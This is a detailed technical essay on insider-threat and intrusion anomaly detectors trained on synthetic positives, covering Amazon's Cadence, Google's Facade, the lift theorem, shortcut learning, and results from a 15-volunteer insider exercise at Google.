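The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.30, 0.25 and 0.19 at the final epoch, and 0.33, 0.38 and 0.24 at the best epoch. Amin and colleagues emphasise the higher figures, but choosing the best epoch requires labelled attacks. The final-epoch figures are a fairer guide to what a company without labelled attacks could expect. On the second dataset, using the labels to choose the epoch more than doubled the number of attacks in the top 261.

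Even the final-epoch results are good for such rare events. On the first dataset, an analyst who examined the top 261 logins would find about a third of the attacks, at a false-positive rate of about 0.017%. But at that rate, a log with ten million events a day would produce about 1,700 daily false alarms. The results also depend heavily on the sample of users. On the third dataset, the top 100 logins contained only five or six attacks.

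Amin and colleagues also compared Cadence with APE, an earlier detector that uses noise-contrastive estimation to judge how probable an event is overall, rather than for a given user. At the final epoch, APE's top 261 events contained 55, 41.5 and 11.5 attacks on the three datasets, fewer than Cadence's on all three. This supports judging events in context, but it is weaker evidence for redrawing fields by their frequency, because the two detectors differ in several ways.

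### Swapping contexts between employees

Facade makes its synthetic positives by combining the context of one natural event with the action of another. Suppose the log shows that Alice, a payroll clerk, opened a payroll table and Bob, a chip designer, opened a chip diagram. Facade labels both events normal. It then makes two synthetic positives, in which somebody with Alice's job and coworkers opens the chip diagram and somebody with Bob's job and coworkers opens the payroll table.

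Both halves of a synthetic positive come from real events, so neither looks wrong by itself. If 1% of natural events involve the staff handbook, about 1% of the synthetic positives will too. The classifier therefore has to learn which contexts go with which actions, because knowing which documents are popular or which employees are most active won't help it separate the two classes. An ideal classifier trained this way would rank events by their lift, which is how often the context and action occur together compared with chance.

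Like Cadence, Facade chooses replacements according to how often they occur, but it moves the whole action at once. If each event records a file and its folder, redrawing only the file would often pair it with the wrong folder, and the classifier could reject the event without using any information about the user. Moving the file and folder together avoids this.

A log of n events allows almost n² such combinations. Facade's 10 billion events could yield as many as 10²⁰ synthetic positives, which is far too many to make, so Kantchelian and colleagues make them during training, within each batch of events that the model processes together, and use ten for each natural event.

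Making synthetic positives this way takes little extra compute because Facade processes contexts and actions separately. One neural network turns the context into a list of numbers, another does the same for the action, and the score measures how far apart the two lists are. For a batch of 1,000 events, Facade has to process 1,000 contexts and 1,000 actions anyway. It can then compare the lists in new combinations to get 10,000 synthetic positives without running either network again. It also doesn't have to store the synthetic positives.

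Some swaps produce legitimate events. Facade only combines halves of events that belong to different people, but if Alice and a colleague do the same payroll work, either could have opened the tables the other did. Kantchelian and colleagues don't filter out these mislabeled events, and argue that with enough data the classifier still learns the right ranking.

A more basic limitation is that swapping produces only one kind of anomaly, in which somebody does what is normal for somebody else. It cannot create an action that nobody in the log has taken. It also cannot teach the classifier to recognise a thief who downloads a thousand of their own team's files in an hour, since each download is normal by itself. The synthetic positives do seem well suited to catching an insider who goes looking through other departments' secrets.

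With this training, Facade ranked some simulated attack events at Google among the most suspicious 1 in 100,000. Kantchelian and colleagues had no comparable system to test it against, so it is hard to tell how much of this result comes from the swaps and how much from the way Facade describes employees and resources. They think the same technique could work for AI agents' activity, but how to describe an agent's context is an open question.

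### Adding known attacks

A team with records of some attacks can use them alongside synthetic positives. Ruff and colleagues consider real anomalies more informative than either artificial ones or data borrowed from elsewhere, such as internet photographs for an image detector. But a classifier trained only on known attacks can classify new kinds as normal, as in the earlier example of a company whose past thieves all took source code.

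Lau and colleagues fix this by adding uniform random points to the known attacks. Suppose that, at this company, events in which engineers read payroll tables have a density of 0.01 in the natural data and 0.0001 among the known attacks. The ratio is 100, so the classifier labels such an event normal. If half of the anomalous examples are instead synthetic, with a uniform density of 1, the density of anomalous examples becomes 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.5. The ratio drops to 0.02, and the classifier labels the event anomalous. The synthetic positives set a minimum density for anomalous examples, so an event can't pass as normal merely because no past attacker did the same thing.

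Lau and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the error of a suitable neural network trained on such a mixture approaches the lowest achievable error as the amount of data grows. The speed depends on the size of the smallest group among the normal examples, known attacks and synthetic positives. The guarantee would therefore be weak for a company with a billion events and 50 known attacks. Based on this result, they recommend using as many synthetic positives as normal events and known attacks combined.

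Their security test uses NSL-KDD, which derives from the same simulated 1998 traffic that Fan and colleagues used. The training data included one category of attack, and the test data included all four. The paper's description of the experiment gives remote access as the known category, but its results treat privilege escalation as the known one, which fits the figures better. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for different numbers of synthetic positives.

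| Synthetic positives per real example | Denial of service | Probes | Remote access | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.553 | 0.298 |
| Random guessing | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.007 |

Without synthetic positives, the classifier did worse than random guessing on denial of service and probes, apparently because it had learned to treat anything unlike privilege escalation, the known attack, as normal. One synthetic positive per thousand real examples produced most of the improvement. Adding more helped little and steadily reduced performance on the known attack, probably because examples of it became a smaller share of the positives. Results for the known attack varied a lot between runs, so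 the size of the loss is uncertain, but its direction is consistent.

The scores are hard to apply to a company's log. Random guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve roughly equal to the share of attacks in the test, so about 43% of the examples in the denial-of-service test were attacks. The table is good evidence that synthetic positives stop a classifier from ignoring new kinds of attack, but it doesn't show whether the false-positive rate would be low enough for practical use.

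Fan and colleagues had already combined known and synthetic examples in 2001, using their one-field changes instead of random points. They added known attacks to the training data one group at a time and tested the classifier on the types that were still missing. The 12 experiments included 122 cases of a missing attack type, and in 92 of them the classifier flagged at least half of the connections as anomalous. It recognised the known attacks about as well as a classifier trained without synthetic positives. The share of its anomaly alarms that were false fell from 2.02% with no known attacks to less than 0.40%. This suggests that even a few kinds of known attack can help a classifier draw a tighter boundary, but the traffic was simulated, so it is unclear how well the result would apply to real traffic.

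Synthetic positives don't help every kind of detector. Lau and colleagues also trained DeepSAD with them. DeepSAD first trains a network to compress and reconstruct its input, then uses the compressed version to separate normal from anomalous examples. Adding synthetic positives improved its results on only 9 of the 24 unseen categories of anomaly across the study's five datasets, and on 2 of the 7 known categories.

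## What a detector learns from synthetic positives

A classifier that learns to separate natural events from synthetic positives in effect learns the ratio of an event's frequency in the logs to its frequency among the synthetic positives. The lower the ratio, the more anomalous the event. Attacks in the logs raise this ratio for similar attacks, making them look more normal. The ratio also depends on how the team chooses to make synthetic positives, so two teams with identical logs can build detectors that disagree about which events are anomalous.

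### Same logs, different rankings

The general result of Steinwart and colleagues concerns the ratio h₁(x)/h₂(x), where h₁ is the density of natural events and h₂ is the density of synthetic ones. If the synthetic positives are uniform random points, h₂ is constant. Ranking events by the ratio is then the same as ranking them by h₁, so the rarest events rank as the most anomalous.

Facade's synthetic positives combine the action a from one event with the context c from another. Since it picks the two halves almost independently, a combination turns up among the synthetic positives with probability P(a)P(c). The ratio becomes

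P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c)),

which is the lift. A lift of 1 means that the action and context occur together as often as they would by chance, and a lift of 0.01 means that they do so a hundred times less often.

Cadence, Amazon's login detector, uses a different score. Its classifier's output also depends on a kind of lift, but Cadence then multiplies by the frequency of the redrawn value, which turns the lift back into a conditional probability.

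| Synthetic positives | What the score ranks events by |
|---|---|
| Uniform random events | how common the event is, P(a, c) |
| One field redrawn by frequency, with a later correction (Cadence) | how common the value is in its context |
| Halves of two natural events (Facade) | lift, P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c)) |

The ratio is undefined for events that occur neither in the logs nor among the synthetic positives, such as the use of a new kind of internal tool introduced after training. Steinwart and colleagues set the ratio to zero for these events, which makes them anomalous by definition. A real classifier has no examples to learn this from, so it could give them any score.

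### Why swapped pairs give lift

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that a model trained on swapped pairs ranks pairs by lift. They assume that the numbers of actions and contexts are finite and that the model can give each pair (a, c) its own score w, with higher scores for more anomalous pairs.

Training minimises a penalty, or loss. A synthetic positive with score w costs ℓ(w), and a natural event with the same score costs ℓ(−w). The function ℓ has to be decreasing, so that high scores are cheap for synthetic positives and expensive for natural events. It also has to be strictly convex and differentiable, with a slope that approaches zero for large inputs. The proof has four steps:

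1. Natural pairs occur with probability P(a, c) and synthetic ones with probability P(a)P(c). If α is the weight on synthetic positives, the expected loss is the sum, over all pairs, of P(a, c)·ℓ(−w) + α·P(a)P(c)·ℓ(w).
2. Each pair has its own w, which appears in only one term of the sum. The best score for each pair is therefore the one that minimises that pair's term.
3. At the minimum, the derivative is zero: −P(a, c)·ℓ′(−w) + α·P(a)P(c)·ℓ′(w) = 0. Rearranging gives α·ℓ′(w)/ℓ′(−w) = P(a, c)/(P(a)P(c)), and the right-hand side is the lift.
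4. Because ℓ is convex, its slope gets flatter as its input grows. When w rises, ℓ′(w) therefore gets closer to zero and ℓ′(−w) gets further from it, so the left-hand side falls. A pair with a higher lift must have a lower score.

So sorting events from highest to lowest score gives the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest lift, whichever ℓ the team chose.

For the most common choice, the logistic loss, the score has a simple formula. Here ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), its derivative is −1/(1 + e^t), and ℓ′(w)/ℓ′(−w) simplifies to e^(−w). Step 3 then becomes α·e^(−w) = lift, or

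w = log α − log(lift).

With ten equally weighted synthetic positives for each natural event, α is 10. Changing α shifts every score by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, had already derived this formula for word2vec, which learns about words by distinguishing real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. Its scores have the opposite sign because a high score marks words that belong together.

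The theorem also shows why Facade can leave legitimate swaps in its training data. Suppose payroll clerks open payroll tables 100 times as often as chance would predict. With ten synthetic positives per natural event, some synthetic positives will pair a clerk with a payroll table, but natural examples of that pairing will still outnumber them ten to one, so its score stays low.

### Two documents

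Suppose a log has 10,000 events, and teams T and U account for 2,000 each. Employees open document D 100 times, and one of those events comes from team U. They open document E only once, and that event comes from team T.

Each of the two single accesses is one event in 10,000, so a detector that ranks events by frequency would rank them equally. A detector that uses conditional probability would also treat them the same, because each access is one of its team's 2,000 events, which gives it a probability of 0.0005.

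Their lifts are very different. Document D accounts for 1% of all events, so team U would have opened it 20 times if it had opened it at the same rate as everyone else. It opened it once, so the lift is 1/20. Document E accounts for 0.01% of events, so team T would be expected to open it 0.2 times. It also opened it once, so the lift is 1/0.2, or 5.

| | U opens D | T opens E |
|---|---|---|
| Natural events | 1 | 1 |
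| Events expected by chance | 20 | 0.2 |
| Conditional probability | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Lift | 0.05 | 5 |
| Synthetic positives, at ten per natural event | 200 | 2 |
| Score with logistic loss | 5.3 | 0.7 |

This is an advantage for activity logs, because companies have huge numbers of documents that only one or two people open. A detector that flagged them for rarity would constantly raise false alarms. Lift also equals P(c | a)/P(c), so people with rare jobs, such as a company's only patent translator, don't get high scores merely because their jobs are rare.

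Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, similarly criticized detectors that score a whole record by its probability, because these tend to flag any record that contains a rare value, which often isn't what the user wants. They instead compared how common each record was with how common its parts were separately, and this worked better on both real and partly artificial data.

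Rarity can be a useful clue, though, and lift removes it. Detectors of lateral movement, in which an attacker moves between machines inside a network, have often relied on rarity. According to *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025), early detectors flagged the least frequent connections between machines, and many later ones flag the connections that a model scores as least likely. If an intruder connects to a server that nobody has used for months, the rarity of the connection may be the best evidence available.

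If somebody from team U had opened E instead, the lift would still have been 5, because the two teams are equally active. So when a document has been opened only once, we cannot tell from its own count whether its owner or a thief opened it.

The remedy is to pool similar documents. Suppose engineers make 20% of the 10,000 events in the log. The log contains 500 payroll documents with four openings each, and one of those 2,000 openings is by an engineer. For the document the engineer opened, 0.8 openings by engineers would be expected by chance, so the lift is 1.25, slightly above chance. For payroll documents as a group, 400 would be expected, so the lift is 1/400.

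Facade pools documents by representing each one with the people who have opened it before. Documents that payroll clerks usually open get similar representations, even if a particular document was not in the training data. This doesn't work for a document that nobody has opened yet, and Kantchelian and colleagues drop the first access to every resource from the data. Facade would therefore never score the single access to E.

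### How low the lift must be

A detector that flagged events with a lift of 0.05 would be useless on a large log, even though a lift that low sounds suspicious. This is because each pair with a lift below a threshold t is, by definition, less than t times as common in the logs as among the swaps. Together, these pairs make up at most 100% of the swaps, so they make up less than a fraction t of the logged events.

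This limits how many alarms a team with a perfect classifier will get. If the team flags events with a lift below one in a million, a log of ten million events a day will produce fewer than ten alarms a day, as long as activity follows the same pattern as before. With a threshold just above 0.05, the limit would be about 500,000 alarms a day. The actual number could be far lower, but that isn't guaranteed.

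A single event has a lift of one in a million only if a million events of its kind would be expected by chance. This can happen in Facade's log of 10 billion events. If a group of employees makes 1% of all events, and 1% of all events involve a certain kind of document, that group would be expected to open those documents a million times by chance. A log of 10,000 events is too small for such a low lift. Smaller companies will therefore find it harder to learn which events are unusual enough to deserve an alarm, although they also have fewer events that could cause false alarms.

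The ceiling doesn't measure how many of the alarms are attacks. A lawyer who collects evidence for a lawsuit may open engineering files that hardly any other lawyer opens, and the lift would be the same if the lawyer were stealing them. The detector finds unusual combinations, but someone still has to find out why they occurred.

When attacks have the same distribution as the synthetic positives, ranking by the lift ratio gives the highest possible recall at every false-positive rate. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Here, attackers would have to pick what to open at random, in proportion to its popularity.

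Real thieves look for particular information. If a payroll clerk goes looking for chip designs, the lift will probably be very low, and the detector should work well. If the thief is an engineer from a neighbouring team, the lift may be 0.3, because engineers on neighbouring teams often read each other's documents. The swaps include both cases, but a company can learn little from a good average result over all swaps about how well the detector would catch the engineer.

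### Limited data and limited models

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can score every pair separately, and Facade has neither. It covers at least 100,000 people and about 100 million resources, so there are at least 10 trillion possible person-resource pairs. The logs contain 10 billion events, so at least 99.9% of these pairs never occur in them.

A combination that never occurs has an estimated lift of zero, and log 0 is minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg have the same problem with word pairs that never appear together. The proof of the theorem requires every pair to have some chance of occurring, since otherwise no finite score minimises the loss. If Facade could score each person-document pair separately, it would treat every person's first visit to a document as infinitely anomalous.

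So a useful detector has to violate the second assumption. Facade has to give similar scores to similar people and similar documents, including combinations that did not appear in its training data. Its two neural networks do this by giving similar people, and similar documents, similar lists of numbers. The theorem therefore describes what the training aims at, but doesn't establish how close a real model gets.

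Levy and Goldberg explain that when such a model can't fit every pair, it fits the common ones best, because a pair's influence on training depends on how often it occurs among the real and random examples. In an activity log, this favours busy teams and popular documents. Scores for small teams and rarely opened documents are likely to be the least reliable, which is a problem because closely held secrets tend to be in rarely opened documents.

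They also measured how close word2vec came to the best possible value of its training objective on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. With one random pair for each real one, it was 31% away when 100 numbers represented each word, and 7% away with 1,000 numbers. With 15 random pairs for each real one, the gaps were 8% and 6%. These results show that a large dataset alone doesn't bring a model to the ideal solution, though the exact figures don't carry over to Facade, which describes people and documents by their features instead of learning a separate list of numbers for each.

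Facade's loss function also differs from the theorem's. Within each batch, it penalises the model when a synthetic positive doesn't score high enough compared with the natural events. Kantchelian and colleagues prefer this because having ten times as many synthetic positives as natural events doesn't affect it. They also want scores to be comparable between people. Some popular loss functions only rank the documents for each person, so a score of 0.8 for Alice might mean something different from 0.8 for Bob.

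The proof doesn't cover Facade's loss. It treats pairs one at a time and requires a strictly convex function, whereas the function inside Facade's loss has flat and straight parts. Kantchelian and colleagues cite another theorem to show that, at one setting, their loss leads to the largest possible area under the ROC curve. Ranking by lift does too, so the two results agree about the ideal. However, Kantchelian's team chooses the setting by experiment, to control how much the model concentrates on natural events with high scores. Lift is therefore only an approximation to what Facade learns, though probably a good one.

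### Shortcuts

A classifier can separate natural events from synthetic positives without learning anything about security. Kantchelian and colleagues call this shortcut learning and construct an extreme example of it.

Suppose the context and the action each contain only the username of the person they came from. The usernames match in a natural event, because one person supplied both halves, but always differ in a synthetic positive, because Facade only combines halves from different people.

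The model in the example uses each of the two usernames to look up a row in a large table of random numbers, and its score is the distance between the two rows. A natural event scores 0 because both lookups give the same row. A synthetic positive scores above 0 unless its two names share a row, which would happen about once in ten million pairs if the table had ten million rows.

This model separates the two classes almost perfectly before any training, but it is useless as a detector because it gives every real event, including every theft, a score of 0.

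The lift theorem doesn't prevent this. If a company has 100,000 equally active employees, a random pair of usernames matches one time in 100,000, while the two usernames in a natural event always match. Each natural event therefore has a lift of 100,000. The model has learned the correct lift from whether the usernames match, but they match in a thief's events too, so this lift doesn't distinguish thieves from other employees.

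Information that identifies the user can end up in a detector's input by accident. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of requests to internal websites. If a team describes each request by all the words in its headers and parameters, those words are very likely to include login cookies, a description of the user's browser or a parameter that names the user. The classifier could then learn which cookies go with which contexts and make little use of what the person requested.

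Time can have the same effect. Suppose the action includes the time of the event, and the context includes the time the company last updated its description of the user. With daily updates, the two times in a natural event are at most about a day apart. If a swap combines an event from March with a context from September, the classifier can recognize the swap from the dates alone, so it would learn to match dates.

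Facade leaves the time of access out of its description of an action. Some traces of time may remain, because both halves contain lists of colleagues, and a list that includes someone hired in November must date from November or later. It is unclear whether the model uses these traces. They would be a weaker shortcut than a timestamp, since most colleagues stay more than a few months.

### Later dates and unfamiliar people

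To check whether the model relies on shortcuts, Kantchelian and colleagues test it on later dates and on users or resources missing from its training data. They train on events up to a certain day and test on two weeks that begin 76 days later. They also remove from the training data every event that involves any of a randomly chosen half of the users and resources.

If activity were spread evenly, only a quarter of the events would remain, because an event is kept only if neither its user nor its resource was removed. They also delete the removed users' names from the lists of colleagues and past visitors that describe the remaining users and resources. They then test the model only on events that involve a removed user or resource. After choosing the model's settings this way, they retrain it without removing anyone.

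Testing on later dates and on users who weren't in the training data should expose a model that has memorised shortcuts, such as which cookie belongs with Alice's context or which contexts belong to the first week of March. Those shortcuts won't help it with a new user or in June.

But a shortcut that works as a general rule would pass the test. For example, a model that checks whether two timestamps are close together would do equally well with new people and in later months. Kantchelian and colleagues claim only that their method detects some shortcuts, which seems right. Another easy check is to look at how much the scores of natural events vary. In the username example, they are all 0, which would be obvious.

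Suspiciously good results are another warning sign. Suppose a company has ten equally active departments, and employees open files at random from their own department only. One swap in ten will then combine two people from the same department, and nothing can distinguish it from a natural event. A detector that uses only departments can therefore reach an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.95, which is 0.9 for the swaps between departments plus half of the remaining 0.1 for guessing. A model with an area of 0.99 must be using something else, which may be real differences between teams or may be a cookie that reveals the swap.

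### What a high score on synthetic positives shows

A team can use held-out synthetic positives to compare two detectors without any examples of attacks. Because of the convergence result of Steinwart and colleagues, the detector with the lower error has usually learned the ratio better. But the team can't learn from this comparison whether attacks have a low ratio.

Some evidence suggests that synthetic tests help in choosing between models. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) used artificial defects to pick an inspection model for each product category, then tested those choices on real defects. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.016 below that of the best possible choices. The best single model for all categories was 0.029 below the same benchmark, even though the researchers had used the real defects to pick it.

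Most of this gain came from faint defects. When the researchers used only moderate or severe ones, the shortfall was 0.024 or 0.025. This fits the earlier point about near misses, because almost any model can reject an obvious anomaly, so obvious anomalies are of little use for telling good models from bad ones. The researchers also trained a detector for parts of a water turbine, which reached an area of 0.98 on artificial defects. They had no real defects to test it on, and *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* states that the detector's performance on real defects is unknown.

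Random swaps mostly produce obvious anomalies. Research on link prediction, the task of predicting new connections in a network, has had the same problem. Researchers often test these models by mixing real connections with random pairs. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) points out that the two members of a random pair in a large network are usually unrelated. Almost none of the random pairs had a neighbour in common, which made them easy to reject.

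The equivalent for an access log would be a document that none of the user's colleagues has ever opened. A model could do very well on random swaps by checking for this alone, without being able to determine whether an engineer has a reason to read a neighboring team's plans.

Harder tests can change which model scores best. *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (2022) introduced two harder ways of choosing the false connections used in testing, and found that the performance and ranking of existing models varied significantly. It also found that a simple method, which mostly stores the connections it has already seen, was competitive with those models.

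A security team could make its own swaps harder by combining only people from neighbouring teams, but more of these swaps would be legitimate. Kantchelian and colleagues give mislabeled examples as a reason to be careful with training methods that concentrate on the hardest cases, and a test that concentrates on them would have a similar problem. If half of the hard swaps could easily have happened at work, low scores are correct for those swaps.

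Levy and Goldberg found that success at the training task can be a poor guide to success at the real one. One of their methods came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of word2vec's objective. Another missed that value by 24% to 266%, depending on its settings, but was better at judging which words have similar meanings.

Facade's designers use synthetic tests twice. They first choose the model's settings by the area under the ROC curve, measured with one random swap for each natural event. They then test the later stages, which filter events and rank people by a whole week of activity, on 100 synthetic "attackers", each made by mixing up to 33 actions of each type from one random employee into the activity of another. This is more like a real attack because most of the person's activity is still their own work. But the borrowed actions are an ordinary sample of another employee's work,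 while a thief would search for particular secrets and might know how to look inconspicuous. Google had to ask some of its employees to imitate such thieves to test whether Facade would catch them.

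## The test against simulated insiders at Google

Google has used Facade to look for malicious insiders since 2018, and it processes billions of events a day, according to Google's *A summer of security*. Kantchelian and colleagues presented it at USENIX Security in August 2026, along with the results of an exercise in which 15 employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for secrets outside their own area of work. This is probably the most complete test so far of a detector trained on mismatched pairs, because the volunteers' activity was mixed with the real activity of a company with over 100,000 employees. Facade ranked one attack event among the most suspicious 3 in a million, but most attack events ranked far lower. If analysts had investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, they would have reached three or four of the 15 volunteers.

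### Describing documents by their readers and people by their colleagues

Facade describes a document by the people who have opened it before, each weighted by their share of the accesses, and ignores its content. If Alice has opened a payroll table six times, Carol three times and Dan once, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The description changes with every access, so it also works for documents created after the model was trained, once somebody has opened them. If another team takes over the table, that team's members will gradually dominate the description.

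An intruder's own visits also change the description. If Bob, a chip designer, opens the payroll table, he becomes one of its past users, so his next visit will look less anomalous. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the first visit still gets a high score.

Facade describes a person mainly by four weighted lists of colleagues:

- people they have meetings with;
- people whose code they review, or who review theirs, with more weight for frequent and recent reviews;
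- people with the same manager and, at half the weight, people who share only their manager's manager;
- people in the same cost centre, an accounting unit that roughly corresponds to a business area.

The weight for meetings is proportional to the number of shared meetings and inversely proportional to the number of participants, so four one-to-one meetings count twenty times as much as four meetings of 40 people. Facade ignores meetings marked as private. It also uses the person's type of job and roughly how long they have worked at the company.

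Facade uses one neural network for people and another for resources. The network for people is the same for every event, but documents, database tables and internal web services each have their own resource network. The score is the cosine distance between the vectors the two networks produce, which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Training moves the vectors closer together for natural events and further apart for mismatched pairs.

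Google's raw logs for one year contain about 10 trillion actions. Facade keeps only one event per person and resource in each two-hour period, and drops resources that more than 2,000 people open in a day, since these would hardly interest a thief. About 10 billion events remain. Preparing them takes a couple of days, and training the model takes a few hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so computing power shouldn't be an obstacle for most large companies.

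### From unusual events to suspicious people

Before analysts see any alarms, Facade uses the filter mentioned earlier to remove those that probably have an innocent explanation. The filter drops a high-scoring event if other people with similar coworkers did something similar at about the same time. Two people, or two resources, count as similar if the networks' lists of numbers for them are close together.

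To save computation, Kantchelian and colleagues require only one other person for the filter to drop an event. This setting could hide a theft by two teammates who take similar files in the same period.

Facade then groups the remaining events by person, because an attack often consists of many events that are each only somewhat suspicious. Simply adding up the scores of a person's events would be misleading, because opening a single internal web page can trigger hundreds of requests. If somebody opens one slightly unusual page and it triggers 200 requests that score 0.7 each, their total would be 140, while a thief who opens three secret documents that score 0.9 each would total only 2.7.

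To avoid this, Facade sorts a person's events into clusters of similar actions, takes the highest score in each cluster and adds these up. The 200 requests would probably form one cluster and contribute 0.7. If the three secret documents belong to different projects, they would form three clusters and contribute 2.7. The method gives higher scores to people who do several different unusual things.

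Kantchelian and colleagues set a requirement that no amount of harmless activity should lower a person's score, but they acknowledge that their clustering doesn't always meet it. They keep the method because it worked well in the exercise.

### Fifteen volunteers and 980 events

The volunteers were full-time employees with an interest in security, most of them software engineers. Each chose one of four goals from a playbook:

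- financial data or ranking algorithms from a media-sharing platform;
- plans, pictures or schematics for the company's next hardware product;
- unpublished AI research, including source code and model weights;
- undisclosed security flaws and internal tools for security research.

The volunteers' playbook didn't specify which documents to look for or how to find them. Up to four people worked on each goal, and they could cooperate. They used their own accounts and ordinary permissions, and were told not to take any data out of the company. Afterwards they reported what they had done, and investigators matched the reports to 980 events in Facade's logs. The investigators left out the volunteers' normal work and events only ambiguously related to the attack.

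| Type of event | Media platform | Hardware | AI research | Security research | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a document | 21 | 123 | 60 | 54 | 258 |
| Querying a database table | 20 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 36 |
| Web or service request | 127 | 176 | 260 | 123 | 686 |
| All types | 168 | 307 | 325 | 180 | 980 |

For the main test, Kantchelian and colleagues trained the model on one year of logs that ended 90 days before the exercise. They chose the settings using held-out ordinary activity and synthetic attackers, so they didn't tune the model to catch these volunteers. They also averaged the results over five training runs, which makes it less likely that the results are due to one lucky run.

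### What a false-positive rate of 0.0003% means

In the talk *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) advertise a false-positive rate "as low as 0.0003%" for single actions such as opening a sensitive document. At that rate, Facade catches only one of the 980 attack events, a recall of about 0.1%.

Even a rate that sounds low would give analysts many events to examine, because ten billion events a year is about 27 million a day. The table shows how many of these events they would have to examine at each rate.

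| Share of events examined | Events a day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000,000 (0.0003%) | about 80 | the highest-ranked one |
| 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) | about 270 | four, all from the hardware goal |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | about 2,700 | almost 10% of those from the hardware goal, and at least one from each of two other goals |

Over the two-week exercise, analysts at the first of these rates would have examined about 1,150 events to find one that belonged to an attack. At the second rate, they would have examined about 3,800 to find four. At five minutes per event, the third rate would require nearly 30 full-time analysts. These numbers are rough because Kantchelian and colleagues round the yearly total to a power of ten. An earlier version of their paper put the number of events during the exercise at about 100 million, which would cut the daily figures in the table to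 roughly a quarter.

Facade still ranked the attack events far better than chance. Examining 1 in 100,000 events turned up four of them, whereas a random ranking would have turned up about 0.01 on average. Some of the 980 events would also have been almost impossible to recognise, such as the volunteers' searches for possible victims in the company directory, since employees look people up there all the time.

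The effect of the filter for common events depended heavily on the type of resource. For documents, the filter made no noticeable difference, and Facade could find attacks at a rate of 1 in 100,000 without it. For database tables, the filter roughly halved the number of events that analysts would have to examine before finding an attack. For web and service requests, it reduced that number more than twentyfold, and without it Facade couldn't find any of these attacks at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

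This may explain why the hardware goal gave the best results. The volunteers who pursued it opened 123 documents, nearly half of all the documents opened in the exercise. Web and service requests, where Facade is weakest, made up 70% of all attack events.

Kantchelian and colleagues suspect that Facade does worse on web requests because it usually identifies a website by its hostname. A single internal site might contain both lunch menus and chip designs, so the list of its past visitors would include almost everybody. They reduce the problem for some well-known sites by extracting more from the address, such as the ticket number in a bug tracker. Engineers' terminal commands are harder still because they often have no obvious identifier.

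### Ten investigations a day

Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that continually examining single events would be too much work for analysts. There would be many events to examine, and the highest-ranked ones are generally unrelated, so analysts would have to learn about a new person and project every few minutes. The researchers therefore also tested a procedure in which analysts investigate people instead. Each day, Facade ranks everybody by their activity over the past seven days, and analysts investigate the people at the top of the list, skipping anyone investigated in the past week.

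At ten investigations a day, or about 140 over two weeks, this procedure found three to four of the 15 volunteers, depending on the training run. That is one volunteer for every 35 to 47 people investigated. Investigating 140 people chosen at random from a workforce of 100,000 would have found 0.02 volunteers on average, so Facade did at least 140 times better than chance. I expect most security teams would find this workload far easier to manage than 2,700 events a day, although Kantchelian and colleagues don't report how long each investigation takes.

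The talk's other main figure, a false-positive rate "lower than 0.01%", matches this result, since ten people are less than 0.01% of the workforce. But that rate is daily, and ten investigations a day add up to 3,650 a year, or about one for every 27 employees. Real thieves are also presumably much rarer than 15 in a fortnight. If one insider a year behaved like the volunteers for two weeks, analysts would carry out 3,650 investigations that year for roughly a one in four chance of catching that person. A thief who stayed active for longer would be easier to catch.

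The method of grouping events made a large difference. Kantchelian and colleagues also tried ranking people by their highest, average or total score, but these methods needed budgets orders of magnitude larger to find as many volunteers. Sometimes analysts found fewer volunteers with a larger budget, because they investigated someone before the attack activity began, which didn't count as a detection, and then had to skip that person for the next week. The rule against repeat investigations still helped overall, because the same people tend to stay near the top of the list for days.

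The test had only 15 volunteers, so the share of insiders that Facade would catch in general is very uncertain. Three or four detections are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 10% to about half. The uncertainty is probably greater still, because some of the volunteers may have worked together.

### A model trained a year earlier

The exercise also provided the test mentioned earlier, in which a year-old model did about as well as newer ones at false-positive rates below 1 in 10,000. Newer models did slightly better between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but those rates would produce too many alarms for a company of Google's size.

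The networks were a year old, but the descriptions of people and documents were up to date. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Facade can also handle people hired after it was trained, without retraining, because it evaluates them by their role and coworkers.

However, the comparison rests on few events. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the main model found four, so a moderately worse older model might have looked much the same. The test is good evidence that the model still works after a year, but weaker evidence that its performance doesn't drop at all.

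### Thefts that the exercise didn't include

The volunteers were told to look for information outside their normal work, which is the behaviour Facade can detect. The exercise therefore couldn't measure how often Facade misses people who steal files they use in their jobs, as Linwei Ding did. Kantchelian and colleagues expect it to miss such thefts, so its recall over all insider thefts must be lower than in the exercise, perhaps much lower.

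Facade is also supposed to catch outsiders who have taken over an employee's account, but none of the volunteers played this role. An outsider might be easier to detect, because they wouldn't know where anything is and might open many irrelevant documents. But they could also be more patient than a volunteer with two weeks to finish, which might make them harder to detect.

An insider who knows how Facade works could try to look more like a member of another team, since employees have some control over whom they meet and work with. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that coworkers would notice the unexpected meetings or code reviews. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

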